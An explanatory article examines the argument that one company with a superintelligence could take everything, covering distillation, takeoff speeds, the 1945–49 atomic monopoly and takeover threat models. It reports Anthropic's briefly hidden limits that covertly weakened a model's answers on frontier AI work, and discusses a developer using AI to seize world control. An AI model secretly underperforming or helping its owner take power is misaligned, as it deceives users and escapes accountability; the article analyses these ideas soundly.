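# Winner-take-all superintelligence and investment as a hedge against it

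## What is the argument that one company could take everything?

Winner-take-all superintelligence is a scenario in which one company builds an AI system far more capable than any other, keeps it to itself and uses it to prevent competitors from building an equal. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at practically all intellectual work. No such system exists yet. Some technologists and investors argue that even a small chance of one company winning everything makes it worth spending very large sums now to avoid being among the losers. They call this spending a hedge, meaning a position that pays off in the outcome where its holder would otherwise lose.

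Whether a company can keep an AI system to itself depends on how it stores and sells the system. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts to make the model perform well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. A customer's software sends a request and the company's computers return an answer, so the customer never receives the weights. A system is proprietary when its developer alone holds the weights and methods and decides who may use it and for what. Other developers publish their weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot planned an open-weight release of its Kimi model, which would let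 companies and governments customize it and run it on their own systems.

Even when the leading company keeps its model's weights private, selling access lets a competitor collect the model's answers. With enough of them, the competitor can train another model, a technique called distillation. This can shorten the company's lead, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level.

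### The argument in a comment thread

In April 2026 Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) described the two companies as "at once partners and rivals". Readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, debated why Google would give a competitor so much money, and some suggested it was a hedge. A commenter called lukan doubted there was anything to hedge against, because any win looked temporary. OpenAI had led, Anthropic had overtaken it, and OpenAI was catching up again. Another, conradkay, expected a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic unless one of them achieved recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better successor, which then designs a better one still. A third, svnt, pointed out that the Chinese Kimi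 and DeepSeek models were only months behind and called AI "a commodity in the making".

In reply to svnt, lebuin thought it much more likely that progress would level off, but said that even a small chance of one company gaining a permanent lead was worth a lot of money today. Then zarzavat objected that a company with a superintelligence could not sell access to it, because customers would use it to build competing models, and could never earn back its investment without selling access. But fc417fc802 answered that the owner could sell access and instruct the system not to reveal anything that would help a competitor build an equivalent, at which point "you can quite literally take over the world".

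Those few comments contain an argument with five premises:

1. One developer builds a superintelligence that others do not have.
2. The developer stays in control of the system.
3. The developer has the system withhold whatever would help a rival build an equal.
4. The developer's lead becomes decisive, so that rivals can neither catch up nor stop it.
5. The gain from winning, or the loss from losing, is so large that a small probability of it justifies large spending now.

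fc417fc802, who put the argument most completely, called the scenario "a wild hypothetical", thought it unlikely that such a system would come about so easily, and doubted that humanity could control one for long. The conclusion was meant to hold despite these doubts because the investments are hedges against "existential tail risks", which only need to be "within the realm of plausibility". A tail risk is an unlikely outcome that would be so harmful that it matters to decisions made today.

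The argument needs more than plausibility, because all four factual premises have to hold and their probabilities multiply. Two people could both fairly call the scenario plausible and still disagree widely about how likely it is. Someone who gives each premise a one-in-three chance, assuming the ones before it, puts the whole scenario at about 1.2%. Someone who gives each a one-in-ten chance puts it at one in ten thousand, and would pay less than a hundredth as much for the same protection.

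The argument also doesn't explain how withholding a system would produce a decisive lead. svnt raised this problem by asking how companies only months apart could shut each other out. Withholding stops rivals from learning from the leader's system, but they could still reach the same point a few months later with their own researchers, chips and models. To make its lead permanent, the leader has to improve faster than its rivals or hold them back. The commenters relied on both mechanisms without separating them. Self-improvement is a claim about technology and holding rivals back is a claim about power, so each needs its own evidence.

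### Good and Bostrom

The idea behind the first premise is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Good reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats the paper as the origin of what people later called the singularity, lebuin's word for the moment when one company gets too far ahead for its followers to catch up.

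Good wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Shorter quotations often leave out this condition, which is an early form of the premise that the developer stays in control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes the condition and credits Good as perhaps the first to set out the essentials of the scenario.

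Good's 1965 argument leaves out competing developers, but Good (1962) discussed them. He thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite link, and would presumably decide to merge. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In this early account, a single machine would come about through international control or merger, rather than through one company beating the others.

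Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority large enough to allow complete world domination. He argued that whether a leading project gets one depends largely on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. The Hacker News commenters imagined a company as Bostrom's leading project and asked what a share in it would be worth.

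### What the winner takes

People who call AI "winner-take-all" can mean that one company would capture most of a market, capture most of an economy or control the world. The argument for each outcome depends on different premises.

A company can take most of a market without superintelligence. On Hacker News, nine_k gave the example of web search, where other engines exist but Google's scale lets it do things that would be uneconomical for a smaller company. It is doubtful that AI models work like search. *Unit economics vs the singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if progress slows, low switching costs and distillation could leave AI companies competing on price. Competitors are also close behind. After the release of Kimi K3, the newsletter Interconnects estimated in *Kimi K3* that the gap between the best open and closed models, or between Chinese and American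 ones, was perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine.

Even so, the leaders could make a lot of money while followers sell cheaper models. An investor told Axios, for *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and that the other 5% might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. In the same article, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. If a 50-fold price difference held for every query, the 5% would account for about 72% of the spending, which the two companies could share without either taking everything.

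The claim that one company could take most of an economy goes further. The Hacker News commenter dragonwriter answered zarzavat's difficulty by proposing that the company sell no access to its system. It would instead use the system to enter other industries, starting where a small investment brings a high return, and put the proceeds into the next industry. Others in the thread thought this too easy. renticulous replied that intelligence alone cannot change the pace set by experiments and regulators, with medicine an obvious case. twoodfin noted that any of Meta's competitors could copy Instagram's software for perhaps $100 million but would still lack its users.

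In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a more political route to the same concentration, starting from human-level AI rather than superintelligence. In his scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals give AI companies a separate legal regime. The companies use that advantage to buy up others until they have absorbed large parts of the economy, such as energy and logistics. Security concerns then bind them to the state, and they become able to punish a country or a disfavored firm by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho treats this as a tail risk and makes the concentration depend on how easily and cheaply others can catch up with the best models. His scenario also has several winners, mainly in the United States and China. An economy can therefore become extremely concentrated without a single developer taking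 everything, and a company that had prepared only for one winner would not be prepared for that outcome.

fc417fc802 had in mind control of the world. The essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes a version in which a tiny group inside a company, commanding obedient and broadly superhuman systems, could choose to take over the United States government and later the world. *AI researchers don't understand the state*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company that wants to end the race would have to stop every other actor on Earth from building dangerous AI. That amounts to gaining control of all governments, and the essay asks why governments would let it. This is a serious objection to the premise of a decisive lead, but it doesn't apply to a company that only wants to dominate the market for AI models.

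The easiest mistake here is to mix two meanings of "take everything" by multiplying the chance that one company dominates AI sales by the value of controlling the world. That calculation would justify almost any investment. It is fairly believable that one company might dominate AI sales, because technology markets have often gone that way, but the prize would then be a large and profitable business. Control of the world is a far greater prize, but it would require every premise in the argument to hold and no government to intervene successfully.

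### Two things called "existential"

The word "existential" can be misread in the same way. When fc417fc802 wrote of a company that views "losing the race as an existential threat", the threat was that a rival would win and end the company's business. Researchers who worry about AI usually use the word to refer to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments. The danger is disputed. *ASI existential risk* cites both Sam Altman, who wrote shortly before co-founding OpenAI that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who calls such talk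 "preposterous".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that even people who see no risk to humanity should recognize superintelligence as an "existential threat to the power of everyone not developing it". The threat applies to governments as well as companies, and all of them could lose their power without anyone dying.

A little algebra shows why the choice of meaning matters. Let *p* be the probability of the bad outcome, *L* the loss it would cause, *h* the fraction of that loss which the hedge would make good, and *c* the cost of the hedge. For a company that goes by expected value, the hedge is worth buying when

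*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a company worth $3 trillion believes it has a 1% chance of ruin. A hedge that covered the entire loss would be worth up to $30 billion to the company, and one that covered a tenth of it would be worth up to $3 billion. This is ordinary insurance reasoning when the risk is the ruin of a firm, because the loss is limited and a stake in the winner can cover part of it, provided the winner still honors its shareholders' claims.

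With human extinction, *L* is vastly larger, but *h* is zero for a shareholding because nobody would be left to collect. Spending could still be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely, but that is different from buying a stake in a competitor. Extinction also fits poorly with the second premise, that the developer keeps control of the system, because the usual fear is that people lose control of it. A company that remained in control could still cause the other kind of catastrophe by permanently taking power from everyone else, and a rival's shares would then be worth whatever that company chose to pay.

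## How could a developer keep what its system knows from competitors?

fc417fc802 proposed that a developer could sell access to its system and instruct it to withhold help from rivals. That instruction would affect only two of the at least seven ways rivals can catch up, because in the other five they never ask the system anything.

| How a rival can catch up | What the developer can do about it | Does instructing the system help? |
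|---|---|---|
| Training a model on the system's answers | Find and close the accounts that collect them, or sell no access | Partly |
| Using the system as a research assistant | Refuse help with AI development | Yes |
| Reading what the developer publishes | Publish less | No |
| Hiring the developer's staff | Pay people to stay, and let fewer of them know the methods | No |
| Stealing the weights or the methods | Improve security | No |
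| Knowing that such a system is possible | Hide the system's existence | No |
| Making the same discoveries independently | Nothing, short of interfering with the rival | No |

### Training on the system's answers

If a competitor uses distillation to train its model on answers that spell out the reasoning, that model can learn the method as well as the result. The competitor can also have the stronger model grade the new model's work, and then train on the grades.

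In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. According to the company, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. They concentrated on Claude's particular strengths, such as coding, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

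These figures come from Anthropic, which says it was wronged and used them to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It described in general terms how it had traced the accounts but didn't publish the underlying records. The figures measure how much the three companies collected, not how much their models improved. Anthropic wrote that their rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it didn't estimate how large a part.

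An instruction to the system would have caught little of this. Anthropic's example of the prompts involved is a request for the model to act as an expert data analyst and back up its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any business might send. The purpose became clear only when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Across all the accounts involved, the average was roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also reach. However intelligent it is, a model answering one request cannot detect the pattern unless its owner also has it monitor the traffic as a whole. Anthropic therefore relies on software that looks for suspicious patterns across accounts, on stricter identity checks and on sharing what it finds with other AI companies and cloud providers.

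A developer can withhold its model's reasoning, which is the most instructive part of an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a customer help page, explains that the company blocks requests that try to extract this reasoning. Competitors then get the model's conclusions without the full reasoning behind them. But they could still train their own systems on any good answer, and the developer has to provide good answers to have a product to sell.

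### Using the system as a research assistant

A competitor's engineers could also ask the system for direct help, such as writing code to train a new model or designing a chip. The purpose of these requests is often clear, so the system could refuse them.

How far a refusal sets a competitor back depends on what else it can use. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. At 1.9, a year's worth of research takes a little over six months. A competitor with no AI assistance would miss the entire speedup, while one with a slightly weaker model of its own would miss only the difference between the two models. That difference is modest while several companies have strong models, but it could be enormous if only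 one had a superintelligence.

AI companies already forbid customers from using their systems to build rival ones. Anthropic's consumer terms bar customers from using its services to develop competing products, including "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay by an AI researcher, quotes this clause and calls the wording "absurdly broad", since it could cover any AI research. In 2023, OpenAI's terms of use already banned customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic told Fortune that such restrictions are standard across the industry, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

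A contract has little effect on a company that is willing to break it or operates where the developer cannot easily sue. If Anthropic's description of the 24,000 accounts is right, all of them violated its terms. A developer might therefore want the system itself to enforce the rule, and Anthropic tried this in June 2026.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for the general public. The same day it published a system card, a 319-page document of safety tests and disclosures. Anthropic restricted four kinds of request. For three of them (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the software told the user about the switch.

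Anthropic treated the fourth kind, "frontier LLM development", differently. This means work on the most advanced large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. In the original wording, which *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reproduces in full, Anthropic wrote that these limits would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could weaken its answers by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked, or giving it a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

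Anthropic named three examples of the work it had in mind: building systems that carry out pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), building infrastructure to train a model across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. It said most AI development and research would be unaffected.

Anthropic's stated reason for the limits was safety. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and the less restricted twin, Mythos 5, cites the danger of speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though Anthropic was uncertain how severe this danger was. The company added that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that technical enforcement would avoid helping those most willing to break them. A heading elsewhere in the document calls the limits "competitive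 use safeguards".

Researchers found the passage within hours. The launch announcement had listed the other three restrictions but not this one, which made the reaction worse. Goldman (2026) collected the responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it gave far more credibility to the view that companies use AI safety as a cover for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, complained that the model would become "a bit dumb" for anyone working on AI for Alzheimer's disease.

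Much of the anger was about the secrecy. A researcher who got a poor answer could no longer tell whether it was the best the model could do. AI safety researchers had this problem too, since their work often resembles developing new models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that its author asked friends in the field whether the limits would affect them, and almost none could tell.

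Anthropic changed the policy the next day and apologized, saying in a statement, "We made the wrong tradeoff." From then on, Opus 4.8 would answer the flagged requests, and the user would see the switch every time. Anthropic had hidden the limits, it explained, because people can probe a visible limit, so it has to be robust, and that takes time (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). The company said it could target a hidden limit more narrowly, with very few mistakes, and release the model sooner. Making the limits visible therefore meant that more harmless requests would trigger them, at least at first.

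As a second reason for keeping the restriction, a company spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies have an edge in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude should not help adversaries erode that edge, for example by optimizing their chips.

The critics got Anthropic to make the restriction visible, but customers still can't use its best public model for this work. The restriction applies to Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, and covers what Anthropic calls a "narrow set" of tasks, such as infrastructure for training across many machines, the design of machine-learning chips and low-level programming for certain non-standard chips. Opus 5 now answers these requests instead, with a notice to the user. Software developers who connect to Claude directly get a refusal labelled "frontier_llm" unless they have arranged for another model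 to take over. *Refusals and fallback*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, says the label means that a request could help someone build a competing model, and warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it.

The critics disagreed with Anthropic about who should be restricted. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about AI improving itself too quickly should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it, so that the frontier stays where it is. Anthropic had done the opposite, which Howard said both advances the frontier and increases the imbalance of power. He was objecting to the inconsistency and does not himself want AI research to slow down. Anthropic could reply that it was worried about competitors with weaker safeguards, and that restricting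 itself would do nothing about them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, accepted that the motive for the restriction might be partly competitive. He thought that motive was also legitimate, and that the only serious mistake was hiding the restriction. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic had assumed that the decision was its to make. The effect on a competitor who needs the help is the same whatever the motive, and a company that wanted to win everything could adopt the same limits and give the same reasons.

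The episode shows that part of fc417fc802's proposal is practical. About two months after the comment, a leading developer was selling a model while withholding help that competitors could use. But the limits were mild, since competitors had other strong models and even Anthropic's replacement was a good one. A reader of the essay on silent safeguards got Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader wrote that the quality of the work was high and that they wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

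With a superintelligence, a developer would find it harder to decide which capabilities to withhold. Anthropic can single out chip design and large-scale training because today's models help competitors most obviously there. A much more capable system could also help them by inventing better mathematics, improving ordinary software or finding a cheaper way to make electronic components, all of which many other customers would want too. To keep rivals from benefiting, the developer would have to withhold more and more of what people wanted to buy.

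### What rivals learn without asking the system

A developer can choose not to publish its methods. AI companies used to describe theirs in research papers, but to a large extent they have stopped. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not disclose the two models' parameter count, architecture, methods or training data. However, a developer cannot take back earlier papers or stop universities and competitors from publishing their own.

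Employees are harder to control. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026, and Neyshabur had left Anthropic by the time of the dispute over Fable 5. A confidentiality agreement can forbid researchers to take documents or disclose secrets, but they will still remember which approaches failed, and that knowledge alone could save a competitor months of experiments. Agreements not to work for a competitor are mostly void in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The developer can pay people enough to stay or show each of them only part of the method, but researchers work more slowly when they can't talk freely to one another.

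Theft of the weights would be the most damaging leak, because the thief would have the system itself. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that stealing its weights would be very challenging for most attackers. But in the system card four months later, it wrote that a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of obtaining Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think such attackers were prioritizing this.

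Instructing the system to keep secrets doesn't protect against someone who has the weights, because they can retrain the model to ignore the instruction. A superintelligence might still help its owner by finding weaknesses in the company's security before anyone else does. That would be a real advantage over today's developers, though it wouldn't depend on what the system tells customers.

Competitors would also benefit from knowing that a superintelligence can be built, because they could then spend with confidence instead of worrying that the whole approach is wrong or that the money will be wasted. A developer that sells access to a superintelligence cannot hide that it exists, and one that uses it only internally would have to explain its sudden success.

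Even if the developer keeps every secret, competitors could discover the same things independently, because they do their own research and often start from the same published ideas.

### The dilemma of access

zarzavat's objection leaves the owner of a superintelligence with a dilemma: selling access teaches competitors, and refusing to sell gives up the income that was supposed to pay for the data centers.

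The choice comes down to what an extra month of lead is worth. Suppose that selling access for a year would bring in a profit *R* and shorten the lead by *s* months, each of them worth *v* to the owner. Selling pays if

*R* > *s* × *v*.

If selling earns $50 billion in profit but shortens the lead by three months, the owner should sell as long as a month of lead is worth less than about $17 billion. It is probably worth less than that in an ordinary market, where a few months' head start brings little more than some extra customers. But if the extra months could decide who dominates the economy, each might be worth far more, and the owner should stop selling. A developer that believed in the winner-take-all scenario would therefore have reason to sell less as it came closer to superintelligence.

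Anthropic has instead lowered its prices. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gave a price of $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends in and $50 per million that the model produces. Five months later, its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) priced the better Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. This doesn't prove that the company rejects the winner-take-all scenario, because a developer that stopped selling while competitors were only months behind would lose its customers to them, along with much of the money it needs for its next model. The dilemma between selling a model and withholding it becomes acute only for a developer with a long lead, which no developer has now.

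A developer can sell to some customers and not others. Anthropic first gave Mythos-class models only to selected organizations, and in June 2026 it offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic said it limited access because criminals could use the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The public got Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards. By November, any organization with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2. Access widened as the models improved, as one would expect if the company was managing misuse rather than hoarding its models.

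A developer can also keep a model entirely to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model, Model 2, for coding, generating data and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out on its own). The company said the model was one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. This is weak evidence of a company saving its best system for itself, but it does show that a developer can benefit from a model in its own research without letting competitors query it.

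Another option is to sell the system's work instead of access to the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. All enterprise customers can buy it, but only vetted ones can directly use Mythos 5.1, the model that powers it. A competitor that subscribed would learn something about finding vulnerabilities but could not ask the model to explain physics or grade another model's answers.

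dragonwriter's idea of using the system to enter one industry after another takes this much further, because the owner would sell no AI services of any kind. Someone who buys a medicine from such a company can analyze the medicine but learns almost nothing about the system that designed it. The owner would earn money without giving rivals any answers to train on, so in principle this resolves the dilemma.

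Entering industries would also take time, even without delays from regulators and slow experiments. A company that started with $10 billion and doubled it every year would need ten years to reach about $10 trillion. If it tripled its money every year, it would still need more than six. Meanwhile, competitors could keep hiring its staff, trying to steal its weights and doing their own research, and its success would encourage them. Entering industries would solve the problem of revenue, but the company would need some other way to keep its lead.

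### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. It sold nobody access to them and did not need the revenue, so it never faced zarzavat's dilemma. The case is therefore a good test of how long secrecy can preserve a lead when the owner does not have to sell anything.

In 1940, before the atomic bomb existed, physicists in the United States began to hold back papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that releases the bomb's energy. During the war the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, told most of its workers only what they needed for their own jobs. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth. It explained the basic physics and, in general terms, how the project had produced its uranium and plutonium, but left out the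 design of the bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made information about weapons and their materials secret by law and allowed the death penalty in the most serious cases. It even stopped the sharing of this information with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. The American and British governments also tried to buy up the world's supply of high-grade uranium ore.

American officials expected this to work for longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build an atomic bomb. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949.

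Soviet scientists learned about the atomic bomb through most of the channels that would be open to an AI developer's competitors. Before the war, they read the open scientific literature. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. After the war, German specialists went to work in the Soviet Union, where Nikolaus Riehl's group helped produce pure uranium metal. The most valuable secrets came from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it.

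The bombing of Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb would work. Two weeks later Stalin set up a special committee with sweeping powers to build one. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that the largest single piece of information anyone could make public about atomic weapons was that they existed, since scientists who know that a problem has an answer are already about halfway to finding it. "Halfway" is a guess, but governments certainly find it easier to fund a project that has already succeeded somewhere else.

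In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that without spying the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. On that estimate, perfect security against spies would have extended the American monopoly from four years to six or seven. Even with the stolen information, Soviet engineers spent most of the four years finding uranium, building reactors and producing plutonium. By 1951 they had also tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the one they had copied.

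The comparison suggests that a developer could delay its competitors by keeping secrets but probably could not stop them. In some respects a company would be in a weaker position than the United States was. It cannot threaten employees with execution for passing on secrets, and they are free to resign and join a competitor. Theft would also help a competitor more. Fuchs's information saved the Soviet Union a year or two of design work but none of the work of building factories, whereas a competitor with stolen weights and enough chips could run the system at once. The Soviet Union also started years behind and had been devastated by the war, while the leading AI companies' competitors already have trained models, large data centers and experienced staff.

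Other differences favor the company. A government that controls the supply of advanced chips might hold back foreign competitors more effectively than the Americans and British could by buying uranium ore. Only a few firms can make the chips, whereas the Soviet Union found uranium in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe it occupied. The United States also chose not to use its monopoly to destroy the Soviet program by force, so the case is weak evidence about how a leader willing to attack its rivals would fare. Finally, a superintelligence could do the research that keeps its owner ahead, while an atomic bomb could not help design the next one.

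## How far ahead would a developer have to be?

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months, but it did not gain control of the world. A developer of superintelligence might need a much shorter or much longer lead to do so, because the outcome also depends on how much AI improves during the lead.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the lead with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before any other has begun. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none ever far ahead of the rest. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome. To estimate the lead, Bostrom looked at earlier technology races and found gaps of a few months to a few years. The United States, for example, launched its first satellite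 in January 1958, just under four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

Take a lead of four months, and suppose the follower goes through exactly the same takeoff as the leader, only four months later. Suppose also that a takeoff multiplies a system's research ability by 1,000, at a steady exponential rate. The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, but it makes the comparison concrete. When the leader finishes, its system is ahead by a factor of

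1,000^(*lead* ÷ *takeoff*),

or by the full 1,000 if the lead is longer than the takeoff.

| Length of takeoff | Where the follower is when the leader finishes | Leader's advantage at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months away from starting | 1,000 times |
| 18 months | 14 months in, with 4 to go | About 4.6 times |
| 10 years | 9 years and 8 months in, with 4 months to go | About 1.3 times |

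In every case, the follower reaches superintelligence four months after the leader. With the two-month takeoff, the follower's system has not begun to take off during the first two of those months. With the ten-year takeoff, the follower is nearly as capable as the leader throughout. Even a thousandfold advantage would be decisive only if the leader could use it to stop the follower within the four months.

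The leader's advantage in the 18-month case depends on how evenly progress is spread over the takeoff. If half of the doublings came in the last four months, the leader would finish about 32 times ahead instead of 4.6. An older estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson also falls in this middle range. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. A four-month lead in a one-year takeoff gives a tenfold advantage on the same assumptions, which might or might not be decisive.

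### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual takeoffs

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a gradual takeoff could still produce a single winner, though many people have taken gradual takeoff as a reason not to expect one. He accepted, for the sake of argument, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he argued, there was at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world if it chose to.

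He started from the claim that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the last three centuries. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860. The equivalent of a 30-year lead would be three years if progress became 10 times faster, and less than four months if it became 100 times faster.

A project could get that far ahead even if it invented less than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has access to the most ideas, even if the others together discover far more. Because it also discovers things slightly faster, its collection of secrets grows faster than anyone else's.

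The remaining danger to the leader was that its secrets would leak, or that it would have to sell something that revealed them. Kokotajlo thought that speeding up research 10 to 100 times would not speed up either of these as much. Spies and employees would still be human, and investors already tolerated years of losses at companies such as DeepMind. England had tried and failed to keep its industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thought a whole economy leaks much more than a single AI project.

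The 30-year figure is the shakiest of these inputs. An army from 1939 would soon have run short of suitable fuel and spare parts in 1910, so it is hard to say how it would have fared. The United States had a huge technological advantage in Afghanistan and still failed to get the political outcome it wanted. The figure also comes from great powers, which were already a large part of the world economy. A company that accounts for one hundred-thousandth of the world's spending would have to double in size about 17 times to match the rest of the world.

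Kokotajlo's illustration also contains an arithmetic slip. In it, a one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. For a six-month lead to equal 30 years, progress would have to be 60 times faster, and for a four-month lead, 90 times faster.

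### Why a shared speed-up doesn't help the leader

A few months after publishing the essay, Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake in it. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so it is one year behind. If everyone's research then becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year and can make up the 100 in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would now need 1,000 secret ideas.

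He compared the projects to identical cars speeding up as they join a highway. If one car enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens with projects if each keeps all its discoveries secret and depends on its own work. A scenario in which a follower goes through the same takeoff four months later rests on the same assumption.

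But most projects get most of their ideas from elsewhere. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, those discoveries speed up its rivals too. The leader still gains a little ground in capability, but its lead in time becomes much shorter. A tenfold speed-up shared by everyone would cut a four-month lead to about 12 days.

In the original argument, faster progress reduced the lead a developer would need from 30 years to three, but didn't reduce the lead it would have. If all developers speed up equally, both shrink by the same proportion. The same applies to Bostrom's comparison. If a ten-year takeoff shrinks to one year and a four-month lead shrinks to 12 days, the leader still finishes only about 1.3 times ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during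 the 20th century.

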